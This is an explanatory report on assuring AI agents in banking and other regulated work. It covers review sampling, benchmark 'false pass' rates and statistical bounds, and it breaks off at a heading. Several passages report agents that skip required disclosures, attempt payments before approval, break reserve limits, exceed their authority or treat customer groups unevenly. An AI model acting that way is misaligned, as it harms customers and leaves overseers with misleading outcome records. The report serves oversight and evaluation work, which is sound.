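# Assuring AI agents in regulated work: sampling, review, monitoring, simulation, retesting and live escalation

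## What changes when an AI system acts instead of answering

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling software tools that can change things outside the conversation. A chatbot that explains how to dispute a card payment only produces text, and a customer who gets a wrong explanation can still ask someone else before anything happens. An agent that handles the dispute opens the case, credits the account and files the claim. Banks, insurers and other regulated firms have to show that such work meets the rules. This is called assurance, which means producing evidence that justifies a stated level of confidence that a system behaves as it should. Firms mostly use methods that are older than agents, such as reviewing a sample of the work, having people grade it and studying the records afterwards. People disagree about whether these methods are enough when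 an agent does the work, and several of them have a commercial interest in the answer.

### One card dispute, step by step

A customer of a retail bank writes in the bank's app that she does not recognise a payment of £64. The app passes her message to an agent built around a large language model, a program that can only take in text and produce text. The software around the model makes it an agent by executing its tool calls, which are requests written in an agreed format, and returning the results to the model as more text. For example, the model might request the customer's last thirty payments.

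Here the first tool call returns two payments to the same furniture shop, for £64 and £46. The agent asks which one she means and whether she has bought from the shop before. She says she ordered a lamp that never came. The case is now one of goods not received rather than suspected fraud, and different rules and deadlines apply, so the agent makes a second tool call to look up the bank's policy. It then has to tell her that her refund will be temporary and that the bank may take it back if the shop proves delivery. A third call opens a dispute record with a reason code, a fourth posts £64 to her account, a fifth files the claim with the card network, and a sixth sends her a confirmation letter.

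All of this is one run, meaning one complete execution of a task from request to end state. The trace is the ordered record of the run, including its messages, tool calls, results and any approvals. Two of the six calls only read information. The other four updated a record, changed a balance, changed a claim and sent a letter. A reviewer checking whether the bank treated this customer properly needs the trace, because the conversation would look the same if the £64 had gone into a stranger's account.

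### How much firms let agents do

Few financial firms yet let an agent do all that alone. The best recent figures for Britain come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full survey, including the questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Most of this use supports people who still make the decisions. 80% used agents for decision support, 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. Including plans for the coming year, no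 more than 9% expected agents to initiate payments, execute trades or approve customer outcomes.

These answers come from firms that chose to take part, and Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) rightly warns against treating them as representative of the whole sector. They do suggest that checking lags behind policy. DIGIT reports that about 94% of the full-survey firms had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and only around half reported periodic reviews of their systems.

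For the differences between one deployment and another, Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA's board commissioned, offers a scale. It runs by what is left for the human to do, in five roles. Applied to card disputes, they look like this:

| Human role | Division of work | In a card dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person does the task and uses AI as a tool | A clerk asks for a summary of the customer's payments |
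| Collaborator | Person and AI plan and act together | Clerk and AI build the case file between them |
| Consultant | AI compares options and recommends; the person guides and decides | AI proposes a refund for goods not received; the clerk decides |
| Approver | AI prepares the action; the person authorises key steps | AI fills in refund and claim; the clerk signs them off |
| Observer | AI acts within limits set in advance; the person monitors outcomes | AI refunds and files; the clerk sees figures and a few cases later |

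Mills does not predict that every use will reach the end of this scale, and lists the review of disputed transactions among the tasks more likely to need human approval, review or escalation. An agent that settles the lamp dispute without human approval is therefore well ahead of common practice. It is also the hardest case to assure. An approver would at least look at the refund before it goes out, though perhaps not carefully. With only an observer, the firm has to rely on what it tested before launch, the limits it built in, and whatever it finds out afterwards.

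### Three inherited practices

Checking work afterwards has mostly meant sampling it. Financial auditors test a selection of a company's transactions and draw conclusions about the rest, since checking every entry would cost more than it is worth. Call centres sample conversations in the same way, because listening to recordings takes time. ContactBabel's *The 2026 UK Contact Centre Decision-Makers’ Guide* (2026) surveyed 215 managers and found that 96% of them record calls, and that two thirds of those record every call. A software vendor sponsored the guide's chapter on quality.

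The usual figures for how many calls call centres review rest on thin evidence. Vonage's *Call center monitoring*, a vendor's guide, says that no definitive standard exists but that anything from 1% to 4% is acceptable, which for many centres means four to eight calls a month for each call handler. Robinson's *Most Contact Centres Monitor Less Than Six Calls Per Agent Every Month* reports a trade poll from March 2013 with 115 answers, in which two thirds monitored six calls or fewer per agent each month. Practice has since changed, and MaxContact's *Sampling isn’t evidence*, a vendor's account of a survey it commissioned of more than 300 British contact centre leaders, reports that 49.5% still sample by hand and 46.7% use AI to review every call. A manual review share of about 2% therefore appears to be ordinary, and it probably reflects staff time more than any calculation of what a sample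 that size can detect.

In manual quality assurance, a supervisor listens to each selected call and grades it against a scorecard, which covers whether the handler verified the caller's identity, gave the required warnings and solved the problem. In the ContactBabel survey, 78% of large centres had a dedicated quality team and 64% had a compliance team evaluating calls. To keep scores fair, the guide recommends that a second person regularly re-check calls a colleague has scored. The practice developed around telephone calls and coaching, and it is less common for other work. 30% of respondents did not evaluate the quality of back-office work, which made up most of what the agent did about the lamp.

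In the third practice, retrospective monitoring, someone studies logs, complaints, refunds and other outcomes once a month or once a quarter, looking for patterns across many cases instead of reviewing a single one. Regulators expect firms to do this. The UK's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, also requires them to monitor those outcomes. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026) describes a review of how firms do so. The FCA allows smaller firms to use a focused set of indicators if they can show how they identify and address harm to customers.

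### Where agents strain them

Errors in a run carry forward. If the agent had picked the £46 payment at the start, it could still have looked up the right policy, given the right warning, chosen the right code and filed a flawless claim about the wrong purchase. A reviewer who checked those later steps one by one would find nothing wrong with them. The chance of an error also grows with the number of steps. If each step of a twenty-step run goes right 99% of the time, and mistakes are independent and never corrected, only about 82% of runs are free of error. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because agents do catch some of their own mistakes. Runs are also getting longer. Mills cites measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, of the software tasks that leading models complete unaided about half the time. The length of these tasks rose from roughly four minutes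 in March 2024 to twelve hours by February 2026.

Some of the steps cannot be undone. A bank can correct a wrong reason code, but money that has reached a stranger's account may be gone by the time the bank finds the case in a monthly review. Mills therefore expects firms to automate more of the tasks that are routine and easy to reverse, and to keep stronger controls on actions that are high in value or material to the customer.

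An agent's speed makes a delay in catching errors more harmful. A clerk who misunderstands a rule gets through a few dozen cases before someone notices, while an agent that misapplies the same rule does so in every matching case, day and night. IBM's *Beyond the black box* (2026), a vendor's paper on managing model risk, argues that agents act too fast for people to review every action by hand, so people must instead design the limits within which agents operate. That is hard to deny, but organisations that review a 2% sample were already not checking everything by hand.

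Agents also vary more from run to run than conventional programs, which normally take the same path when given the same input. An agent may ask a different question, call its tools in another order, or skip a tool, so one good run is weak evidence that the next will be good. Mills points out that models can answer similar questions differently when the wording, context or settings vary, and that a firm may have to show why it treated one customer differently from another.

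The system under review may change without the firm touching it, because the model often belongs to an outside supplier. Such suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems in the Bank of England survey and 53% of those that firms rated highly material, according to Legal 500; for the highly material ones, 81% of firms relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, lists change management and model updates among the contract terms now getting more attention. After an update, a sample drawn earlier describes the previous version of the system. The supplier may also hold the trace. Goel's *Evaluating Emerging AI Systems in Financial Services* (2026) summarises a workshop where bankers and regulators heard that, in that case, the firm may only be able to compare inputs with outputs.

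### Do the old practices fail?

Vendors of testing products say that existing assurance methods struggle as AI agents spread. When the Edinburgh company Aveni (2026) announced a pilot of its product Agent Assure, it said that assurance based on "sampling, lagging reviews, and human-intensive processes" struggles to protect customers. Agent Assure tests agents in simulated conversations and monitors them once they are live. Aveni therefore sells an alternative to the methods it criticises, which is a reason to examine its argument closely but not to dismiss it.

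The company makes the argument at length in Aveni's *Sampling 3% of interactions and calling it oversight*, which ends by recommending another of its products, one that reviews every interaction automatically. The article imagines a firm with 100,000 customer interactions a year and a review team that looks at 3,000. Failures cluster, it argues, around particular products, customers or flawed AI recommendations, and a random sample rarely picks up enough of a cluster to show the pattern. Its own numbers do not bear this out. If the same flaw affects 500 of the 100,000 conversations, a random 3% contains about 15 of them, which is plenty for an alert reviewer. If it affects 20, the sample will more often than not contain none. So rarity defeats the sample, and clustering as such does not. (Clustering can even help, since fifteen copies of one mistake are easier to recognise as a pattern than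 fifteen unrelated ones.)

Aveni's complaint about timing is stronger. A reviewer who hears last month's call this month is too late to help that customer or anyone who has met the same fault since. But some of that delay comes from the review schedule, since a firm can draw its sample every day. Aveni also complains that two assessors often score the same interaction differently. Participants in the workshop that Goel describes, who had no product to sell, likewise questioned whether human evaluation should be the gold standard, given how much evaluators disagree. That disagreement does not show that automatically reviewing every interaction works better. MaxContact, another vendor, acknowledges in *The 2026 UK Contact Centre Conduct Risk Report* (2026) that problems are still getting past regulated contact centres, although almost half of them now have AI reviewing every call.

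*Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, by Matthew Arthurs in Insurance Thought Leadership, argues instead that sampling is sound but firms misuse it. "The problem is not sampling itself", Arthurs writes; the mistake is to treat a sample of decisions as a system for governing them. (Arthurs too has something to promote, a framework for allocating decisions between people and machines.) The article's example is an insurer whose output grows from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 while the review team stays the same size. If that team can review 100 cases a week, the share it reviews falls from 10% to 2%. This matters little for measuring a common error, because 100 randomly chosen cases are almost as informative about 5,000 decisions as about 1,000. But the number of unreviewed decisions grows from 900 a week to 4,900, and these may include rare disasters. Arthurs concludes that no audit percentage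 is right for every kind of decision, and that scrutiny should rise when the model, the data or the pattern of complaints changes.

Sampling has one advantage when a single agent does all the work, because every review is evidence about the same system, at least until someone changes it. Eight hundred reviews spread over a hundred clerks would give only eight per clerk, too few to judge any of them.

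The Mills Review says AI lets firms watch their activity continuously instead of relying only on "manual sampling", so they can notice sooner when customers are in difficulty, when fraud patterns emerge or when a product begins to cause harm. The passage treats sampling as one of the slower methods that AI could supplement. It doesn't support the vendors' position, because it makes no finding about how well sampling works as a check on agents. A separate passage on governance is relevant to agents. It says firms must extend their governance from validation at deployment to live monitoring for drift, degradation and outliers, because models update continuously, draw on third-party inputs and behave probabilistically. This supports adding live monitoring to the old practices, but leaves open how large a sample should be, who should grade it, and whether live monitoring will catch the failures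 that matter. The FCA has since taken a similar position, asking for "continuous, conditional assurance" of agents, in the wording of The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

Practitioners do not regard live monitoring as a solved problem either. In April 2026, the Alan Turing Institute held a workshop with the FCA for more than 30 senior people from banks, insurers and regulators. When Goel polled the workshop, whether monitoring can detect harmful failures in time was among the questions hardest to answer credibly with current methods. The poll was small and measured opinion, but most respondents deploy or govern these systems themselves.

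### The disputes agent

Much of the disagreement disappears once one asks which failure each practice is meant to catch. In an invented example, a retail bank lets an agent like the disputes agent above handle 40,000 card disputes a month, or about 1,300 a day. The bank's quality team reviews 2% of them, or 800 runs a month. Three things go wrong.

In 5% of runs, the agent leaves out a required disclosure, such as the warning that the refund is temporary. This error, the common omission, affects about 2,000 customers a month, most of whom will never notice. The agent may still file the dispute correctly. When it does, the run is a false pass, meaning that the end state is right but a required step is missing.

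The rare, severe error is sending money to a stranger's account. The agent does this in 1 run in 10,000, or about four times a month across 40,000 runs. One month's errors may have nothing in common with the next month's.

The sudden fault begins on day 10, when someone changes the tool that posts refunds. From then on, every dispute of one kind, say those over cancelled subscriptions, posts wrongly. These disputes make up 2% of traffic, or about 27 a day, so the agent mishandles about 560 of them by the end of a thirty-day month. A quality team that grades its sample in the first week of the following month starts too late to prevent any of these errors.

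## Deciding what counts as a failure and how rare it must be

The bank example makes the job look easier than it is because its three failures are already defined. A real bank has to start from regulations, a card network's rulebook and its own procedures, and turn these into conditions that a reviewer or a program can check against a trace. Researchers have given this work little attention. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers on building agents. Testing accounted for the largest share of the contributions, and requirements (settling what the software must do) for the smallest.

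### From a legal duty to a check

Regulation E, the US rule on electronic payments such as debit card purchases and cash withdrawals, provides a small example. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*, a bank may require a customer who reports an error orally to confirm it in writing within ten business days. A bank that requires this must tell the customer so, and give the address for the confirmation, when the customer makes the oral report.

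The bank has to decide when the duty applies. The customer must have reported an "error" as the rule defines it. The definition covers unauthorised transfers and wrong amounts but does not list goods that never arrived, so the lamp dispute would probably not qualify even at an American bank. The customer's opening message might have qualified, because she said she did not recognise the payment. The report must also be oral, and someone has to decide whether a message typed into an app counts as oral or written. A checker that gets these conditions wrong will fail runs in which the duty did not apply, or pass runs in which the agent did not fulfil it.

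As evidence, the trace should contain a message that states the requirement and gives the address. A program can check whether the address appears and whether the message came before some other event. A person or a judge model (a language model used to grade another system's traces) has to decide whether a loosely worded sentence conveyed the requirement.

Evaluators also have to decide when the notice is due, because "when the consumer gives the oral notification" does not correspond to any single entry in a log. In *CXBENCH*, a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulated work, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) require the agent to give the notice before it asks the customer to confirm the draft of the dispute. They acknowledge that they chose this checkpoint themselves and that Regulation E sets no such deadline. An agent that gave the notice one message later would fail the check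 but might still have complied with the law.

Checking compliance with other duties requires evidence from outside the conversation trace. For example, according to CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors*, the official commentary, a bank must begin investigating promptly after an oral report of an error and may not wait for the written confirmation.

| | Notice of written confirmation | Prompt investigation |
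|---|---|---|
| When the duty applies | The customer reports an error orally and the bank requires written confirmation | The customer reports an error orally |
| What the bank must do | State the requirement and give the address | Start investigating without waiting for the confirmation |
| Evidence | A message containing both, early enough in the trace | Times recorded in the case system, possibly after the run has ended |
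| How to decide | Fixed rule for the address and the order; judgement for the wording | Fixed rule, once the bank has put a number on "promptly" |

### What CXBench measured

Yu and colleagues did this for 55 obligations, which they merged into 53 "rule cards". Each card links a provision to when it applies, the behaviour it requires, the evidence in the trace and the check. A language model used the cards to draft 120 tasks, 20 each for banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. In one banking task, a cash machine has paid out $60 but debited $100. The agent talks to a language model that plays the customer, and it calls tools to look up records and draft the dispute. The surrounding software submits the draft once the customer has confirmed it.

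Every run gets two verdicts. An outcome check tests whether the run ended in the right state, which here is a filed dispute with the right details. A process check tests whether the agent took the required steps in the right order and with the right authority. In CXBench, a run passes the process check only if it satisfies every fixed rule that applies and the judge model finds no fault.

Seven models attempted each task once, which gave 840 runs. Of these, 582 (69.3%) passed the outcome check, but only 116 (13.8%) passed both checks. The other 466 runs that passed the outcome check were false passes. They made up 55.5% of all runs and 80.1% of the runs that passed the outcome check. The second figure is the one that matters to a firm that checks only outcomes, because it would have counted all 582 runs as successes.

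The gap was widest in banking, where 94.3% of runs passed the outcome check but 5.7% passed both checks. In telecommunications the figures were 67.1% and 26.4%. In healthcare 13.6% of runs passed the outcome check, so the process check had few passes to overturn. Some models also changed rank when the process check was added. The models glm-5.1 and deepseek-v4-flash tied at 77.5% on outcomes, but glm-5.1 passed both checks in 21.7% of runs and deepseek-v4-flash in 13.3%. Such differences are uncertain with 120 runs per model, and only six of the 21 pairwise comparisons between models were statistically significant.

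### How much weight the result can bear

The 80% figure depends on a strict definition of failure. The judge model labels its findings critical, major or minor, but any failed finding fails the run. This rule is harsher on long checklists, because small chances of error add up over requirements as they do over the steps of a run. For illustration, an agent that meets each of ten requirements 85% of the time would meet all ten in only about 20% of runs, though the number of requirements varies across CXBench's tasks. The result is therefore compatible with agents that get most things right most of the time, and it doesn't measure how many of the 466 false passes would have hurt anyone.

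Not every rule is a law. One insurance rule comes from an institution's own workflow and requires the agent to read a policy summary before checking whether the caller has authority to report a claim. Agents broke this rule in 47 of the false passes. But no single fixed rule explains the gap. When Yu and colleagues removed the fixed rules one at a time, the largest gain for any model was five percentage points, in a comparison that left out the weakest model.

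The customers and their records are synthetic, and the tasks were derived from the rule cards, so nearly every case was built to contain a duty that an agent could miss. Real traffic contains many easier cases. The banking figure comes from 20 tasks, and eight of the 140 banking runs passed both checks. The graders also make mistakes, and the judge model disagreed with an expert on 14 of the 120 runs used to tune it. There are no results for human clerks on the same tasks, so the 13.8% figure can't be compared with the performance of the call centre an agent would replace. The models tested are not the newest, and one newer model, gpt-6-astra, was used only as an alternative judge.

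One experiment in CXBench shows how much the definition of failure can change a result. Yu and colleagues compared the normal arrangement, in which software submits the draft, with one in which the agent submits it directly. They used a single model, gpt-5.4, on the same 120 tasks. The share of runs passing both checks fell from 20.83% (25 runs) to 0.83% (one run) when the agent submitted directly. This drop is weak evidence for barring agents from submitting, because the scoring still included checks that penalise direct submission, so the agent lost marks for using a tool it had been given. When the same direct-submission runs were scored without those checks, 22 passed (18.33%), and the remaining difference from 25 could easily be chance.

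### Why other benchmarks find smaller gaps

Studies other than CXBench have also found agents that reach the right outcome by the wrong route, but they disagree widely about how common this is. *SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on over 900 customer-service cases in seven domains. The benchmark holds each procedure in two forms: plain-language instructions for the agent and program code that serves as the answer key. An early version of the work, *AgentOrca* (2025), describes three checks: whether each action was permitted, whether the final database matches the one the code produces, and whether the agent made every required verification before acting. The last check catches an agent that transfers money without looking at the balance, even if the balance happens to be sufficient. In that version, procedural failures were the most common kind of error. Many of the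 models, which are now old, passed 30% to 50% of cases. Grading by code avoids the errors a judge model could make, but code can't easily detect whether an agent made a customer a misleading promise.

A benchmark from the payments industry shows a much smaller gap. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 50 long tasks from the procedures of a large payments company, with 601 tools and 789 documents, some out of date. Fixed checks test whether the agent reached the goal, followed the process and left protected records alone. GPT-6 Sol reached the goal in 64.7% of runs and passed every check in 61.3%, so only about 5% of its apparent successes were false passes. Claude Opus 5 had no false passes in 50 runs. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B reached the goal in 42.0% of runs and passed every check in 32.7%, so 22% of its apparent successes were false passes.

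Three more results widen the range. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, regraded runs on tau-bench, a widely used test of airline and retail service agents, and judged 27% to 78% of the successes corrupt, depending on the model and the domain. They checked what agents told customers as well as what agents did. They also found faults in the benchmark, including tasks that rule out legitimate solutions. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) reports that 151 of 164 runs with a correct final state failed at least one check along the way. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), by contrast, found violations in only 1% to 5% of successful runs on the airline tasks of tau-bench's successor.

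| Study | Work tested | What the process check covers | Outcome passes that fail it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation* | Enterprise tasks with numerical results | Every check on the path taken | 92% |
| Yu and colleagues | Customer service in six regulated domains | Disclosures, promises, order and authority | 80% |
| Cao and colleagues | Airline and retail service | Actions, and the truth of statements to customers | 27–78% |
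| Zhao and colleagues | Payments and treasury | Approvals, reserves, protected records | 0–22% (seven best models) |
| *Policy-Verified Self-Training* | Airline service | Encoded policy clauses | 1–5% |

The models differ between these studies, but much of the spread in false-pass rates probably comes from the checks. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* explains that the airline outcome check compares the whole final database with the expected one, so an agent that makes a forbidden change usually fails on outcome as well. Even so, it cites another set of runs in which a small model without safeguards broke a rule in 17 of 98 passes. CXBench has a narrower outcome check and a longer list of process requirements. A false-pass rate therefore depends as much on how the two checks differ as on the agent, and the 80% can't be assumed to hold at a bank that uses different checks. But an outcome check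 at any bank will fail to show whether an agent met a duty that leaves no mark on the final state, such as giving a spoken or typed disclosure.

A bank that writes its own checks should test them before relying on them. Zhao and colleagues replayed a known good solution for every task, to prove that an agent could meet all the requirements at once, and then ran the checks on runs with deliberate violations. The replay matters because if a task's rules are impossible to satisfy, a failure is evidence of a flawed test. This may be true of 35 of the 648 tasks in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026). Eight models attempted each task several times, and on those 35, models finished the work but never without exceeding their authority.

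### Per step, run, customer or day

The same mistakes produce very different rates depending on what the bank divides by. The disputes agent's common omission, a missing disclosure, affects 5% of runs. Each run has six tool calls, so the rate per call is 0.8%. A customer who raises three disputes has about a 14% chance of having at least one disclosure missing. The agent omits the disclosure about 67 times a day, so 100% of days have an omission.

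To measure harm to customers, it usually makes sense for the bank to count failures per run, including only the runs in which the failure could have happened. If only half of disputes end in a refund, 1 misdirected payment in 10,000 runs is 1 in 5,000 refunds. Counting failed checks instead exaggerates the number of separate mistakes, because one early mistake can cause several later checks to fail. In *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation*, an average of 6.34 failed checks per run traced back to 2.65 root causes. Engineers need the root causes to repair the agent, while the complaints team needs to know how many customers were affected.

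Neither unit measures the sudden fault well. Its 560 wrong postings are 1.4% of the month's runs, which makes it look milder than the common omission. But from day 10 the agent gets every dispute over a cancelled subscription wrong, and the total depends only on how long the fault lasts. The bank should count it as one event and record its duration and the number of customers affected.

### Severity and reversibility

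Two runs from BizAgentBench show why a bare count of failures is not enough. In both, the agent achieved the goal but failed the process check. In the first, the agent tried to make a payment before the customer had approved it. The control worked: the tool refused the payment, which went through only after the customer approved it. In the second, the agent paid out all $60 from an account that had to hold at least $20 at all times. Later credits brought the balance back to $28.66, so the account looked healthy at the end, but the agent had broken the reserve requirement. Eight of Qwen3.8-27B's 14 false passes were refused attempts like the first. A bank should still record these attempts, since they show what the agent would do without the control, but it should not count them as breaches.

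How far a mistake can be undone often depends on when someone notices it. Under Regulation E, a bank that needs more than ten business days to investigate must normally credit the customer's account in the meantime, unless it required written confirmation from the customer and didn't receive it within those ten days. The investigation can then run to 45 days, or 90 for a debit card purchase in a shop. An agent that doesn't tell the customer to send written confirmation may therefore leave them without the money for weeks. The bank can fix this omission with a phone call if it notices the next day, but the omission is more serious after ten business days.

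A bank should be wary of copying how benchmarks handle severity. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026), which covers compliance in multi-agent systems, weights each violation by a severity taken from the underlying regulation or policy, then combines task success and compliance into a single score. Such a score can let many well-worded letters offset a payment to a stranger. Cao and colleagues disqualify a run for any violation, which prevents such trade-offs but treats a slip and a disaster alike. It is safer to set a separate limit for each type of failure.

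### Setting a tolerable rate

Regulation E sets no tolerable rate for missing notices, so each omission is a breach that the bank must correct when it finds it. Any tolerable rate is management's own threshold for stopping, restricting or repairing the agent. Management has to set it before choosing a sample size because it determines what the bank's checks must be able to detect.

One way to set the rate is to work back from harm. Suppose shops prove delivery in a fifth of disputes, and the bank then takes back the refund. The disputes agent omits the warning in 2,000 of its 40,000 runs a month, so about 400 customers lose a refund they thought was theirs. If the bank decides it can accept and compensate 40 such cases a month, the tolerable omission rate is 40 divided by 8,000 (a fifth of 40,000), or 0.5%, which is a tenth of the agent's current rate.

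For misdirected refunds, the bank could reasonably set a looser limit for small amounts than for large ones. If a £64 refund goes astray, the bank can pay the right customer and absorb the loss, as long as it finds out. A missing £6,000 refund could leave the customer unable to pay the rent in the meantime. For simplicity, the table uses one limit for refunds of every size, and all its limits are invented.

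| Failure | Unit | Can the bank undo it? | Now | Tolerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common omission | Runs in which the warning is due | Yes, until it takes the refund back | 5% | 0.5% |
| Rare severe error | Runs | Often not; the money may be gone | 1 in 10,000, about four a month | 1 in 500,000, about one a year |
| Sudden fault | Disputes affected before someone stops it | Mostly, by correcting the postings | About 560 | 30, about one day's worth |

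The first limit is a proportion that a modest sample can estimate. The second is so low that the bank could review every run for a month, find no failures, and still not know whether the agent meets it. The third is a limit on time, which a proportion in a monthly report would not express.

### Failures that no single run shows

Reviewers cannot detect some failures from a single trace, however carefully they read it. Cao and colleagues call one of these procedural inequity, where an agent applies its procedures unevenly, for example by demanding additional verification from certain groups of customers. An agent can properly ask a customer for a receipt, but asking twice as often when customers write in imperfect English may be improper, and only a comparison across many similar disputes would reveal it. An average can also hide uneven treatment, since an overall omission rate of 5% could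 be 3% for nine in ten customers and 23% for the rest.

So the bank needs a condition on groups of runs, such as a maximum difference between customer groups in how often the agent asks for extra proof in disputes of the same kind and size. The bank also has to decide which customer groups to compare, and it may lack the data to compare them. For example, a bank that doesn't record disability can't calculate the difference directly and would have to rely on a proxy or on customers who volunteer the information.

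Agents can also cause harm together even when each follows its instructions. BizAgentBench includes a version of this in its tasks, where a permitted action in one workflow can use up funds that another workflow needs. Suppose the disputes agent at the retail bank posts a temporary £64 refund, with the proper warning. A second agent, which collects overdue loan payments, finds money in the account and takes it. The shop then proves that it delivered the lamp, and the bank takes back the refund. The customer is now overdrawn and owes a fee, although a reviewer could pass both agents' traces.

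The condition that failed applies to the customer's account, which the bank's own reversal of a refund should not push into charges. Regulation E includes a limited rule of this type. After a bank notifies a customer that it is taking back a temporary credit, it must honour certain payments for five business days without charging overdraft fees on them. To check such a condition, the bank has to join both agents' records by customer and test the balance after every change, as Zhao and colleagues do with the reserve. It also has to make someone responsible for the result, because the teams that run the disputes and collections agents would each find that their own agent had done nothing wrong.

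## Choosing how many runs to review, and which

Each month, the bank reviews 800 of the disputes agent's 40,000 runs, and it now has a limit for each type of failure. Whether 800 reviews are enough depends on which limit the bank wants to check. The calculations below assume at first that the bank picks runs at random, with every run equally likely to be reviewed.

### What 800 random runs can show

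Suppose a failure occurs in a share p of runs, and a reviewer who reads a failing run recognises the failure with probability s (the reviewer's sensitivity). Each reviewed run then has probability ps of producing a finding. The chance that n reviewed runs produce no findings is (1 − ps)^n, so the chance of at least one finding is 1 − (1 − ps)^n.

The common omission occurs in 5% of runs (p = 5%), so perfect reviewers (s = 1) would find about 40 in 800 runs, enough to measure the rate as well as detect the problem. The standard error of the estimate is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 800), or 0.77 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 1.5 points. The bank's estimate will therefore usually fall between 3.5% and 6.5%, far above its limit of 0.5%. Reviewers who catch only three omissions in four would report about 3.75%, which is too low but leads to the same decision.

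For the rare severe error, p is 1 in 10,000, so the chance that the sample contains at least one is 1 − 0.9999^800, or 7.7%. A simpler estimate is close: the agent misdirects about four refunds a month, and each has a 2% chance of being sampled, which gives roughly 8%. On average, the bank would wait about a year for its first finding, and the agent would misdirect about 50 refunds in that time.

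Many runs can fail even when a reviewed sample contains no failures. Under the rule of three, finding no failures in n runs bounds the failure rate at about 3/n with 95% confidence. This approximates the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where p is the highest failure rate that would produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time. For 800 clean runs, the bound is 0.375%, or 150 failing runs a month out of 40,000. If reviewers catch only a share s of failures, the bound rises to about 3/(ns). When they catch three in four, it is 0.5%, or 200 failing runs a month.

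Bank examiners already use this calculation. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, gives the exact form in its examiner handbook *Sampling Methodologies* (2020) as n = ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − p), where C is the confidence level and p is the error rate to rule out. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of items are wrong, an examiner must review 299 items and find no errors. The formula doesn't include the size of the population, so a fixed review share such as 2% doesn't by itself determine how confident the examiner can be.

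The strictest tolerance in the OCC table is 1%. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, which is more than the bank reviews in three years. The bank's actual limit for misdirected refunds is 1 in 500,000, which takes 1.5 million clean runs to show, or more than three years of reviewing every dispute.

Even the omission limit is hard to demonstrate with a monthly sample of 800 runs. About 600 runs with no omissions would show a rate below 0.5%, but a single omission in 800 raises the upper bound to 0.59%. Suppose engineers repair the agent and it now omits the warning in 0.25% of runs, half the limit. A sample of 800 would contain two omissions on average, and the bank would get a sample with none in only about one month in seven. For an 80% chance of demonstrating that this agent meets the limit, the bank would have to review about 3,900 runs. The OCC cautions its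 examiners that its sample sizes work only if they expect to find no exceptions.

These bounds describe the agent's underlying failure rate. A bank that only wants to know what happened last month can review fewer runs, because each run it reads leaves one fewer unchecked. The appropriate formula is the hypergeometric bound. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of bugs in the software that compiles and runs AI models, uses it for a sample of 600 records in which reviewers found four wrongly excluded. With the same formula, the bank could rule out four or more misdirected refunds among last month's 40,000 runs if it read about 21,000 of them, still more than half, and found no misdirected refunds.

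### Why a sudden fault is easier to find

The sudden fault affects about 27 disputes over cancelled subscriptions a day, and a 2% sample picks up one of them roughly every two days. If the bank draws and reads its sample daily, the chance that it has reviewed at least one affected dispute is 42% after one day, 80% after three and 96% after six.

The bank can do better because the fault affects every dispute of that kind, so reviewing one is enough to find it. Suppose the bank sorts disputes into 20 kinds and reviews one of each every day. This uses 20 of its about 27 daily reviews and is certain to include a cancelled subscription on the first day. With a plain random sample, the bank would need 149 reviews that day for a 95% chance of including one.

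The bank can be certain only if it has guessed correctly how faults will divide its traffic. A fault that affected only joint accounts would be spread across the 20 kinds, and reviewing one run of each kind would find it no faster than picking runs at random.

### Reviewing some groups more heavily

In stratified sampling, the bank divides the runs into groups and draws at random from each. It can review some groups more heavily than others and still estimate the overall failure rate if it weights each group's failure rate by that group's share of all runs.

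Leaving out the weights can badly distort the result. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes a check of language models' labels for 1,400 tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark. Reviewers examined 90 tasks, oversampling the suspicious categories. They found two wrong labels, a raw error rate of 2.2%. Both came from a category in which they had examined 25 of 149 tasks, so the weighted estimate is (149/1,400) × (2/25), or 0.85%.

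Uneven sampling also reduces precision when the groups differ greatly in size. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 human checks divided equally among the groups, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points. Dividing the checks in proportion to group size reduced it to 2.46 points. Neyman allocation, which also gives more checks to groups with more varied results, reduced it to 2.41 but requires knowing the failure rates in advance. If the bank only wants the overall rate, proportional sampling is a sensible default.

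Proportional sampling is a poor default for detecting uneven treatment. Suppose, as before, that the 5% average combines a rate of 3% for most customers with 23% for a group that makes up a tenth of disputes. A proportional sample of 800 runs contains only 80 from the smaller group, enough to measure its rate to within about 9 percentage points. If the bank instead reviews 400 runs from each of the two groups, that margin narrows to about 4 points, while the margin on the overall rate grows only from 1.5 to 1.6 points.

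### Reviewing every large refund

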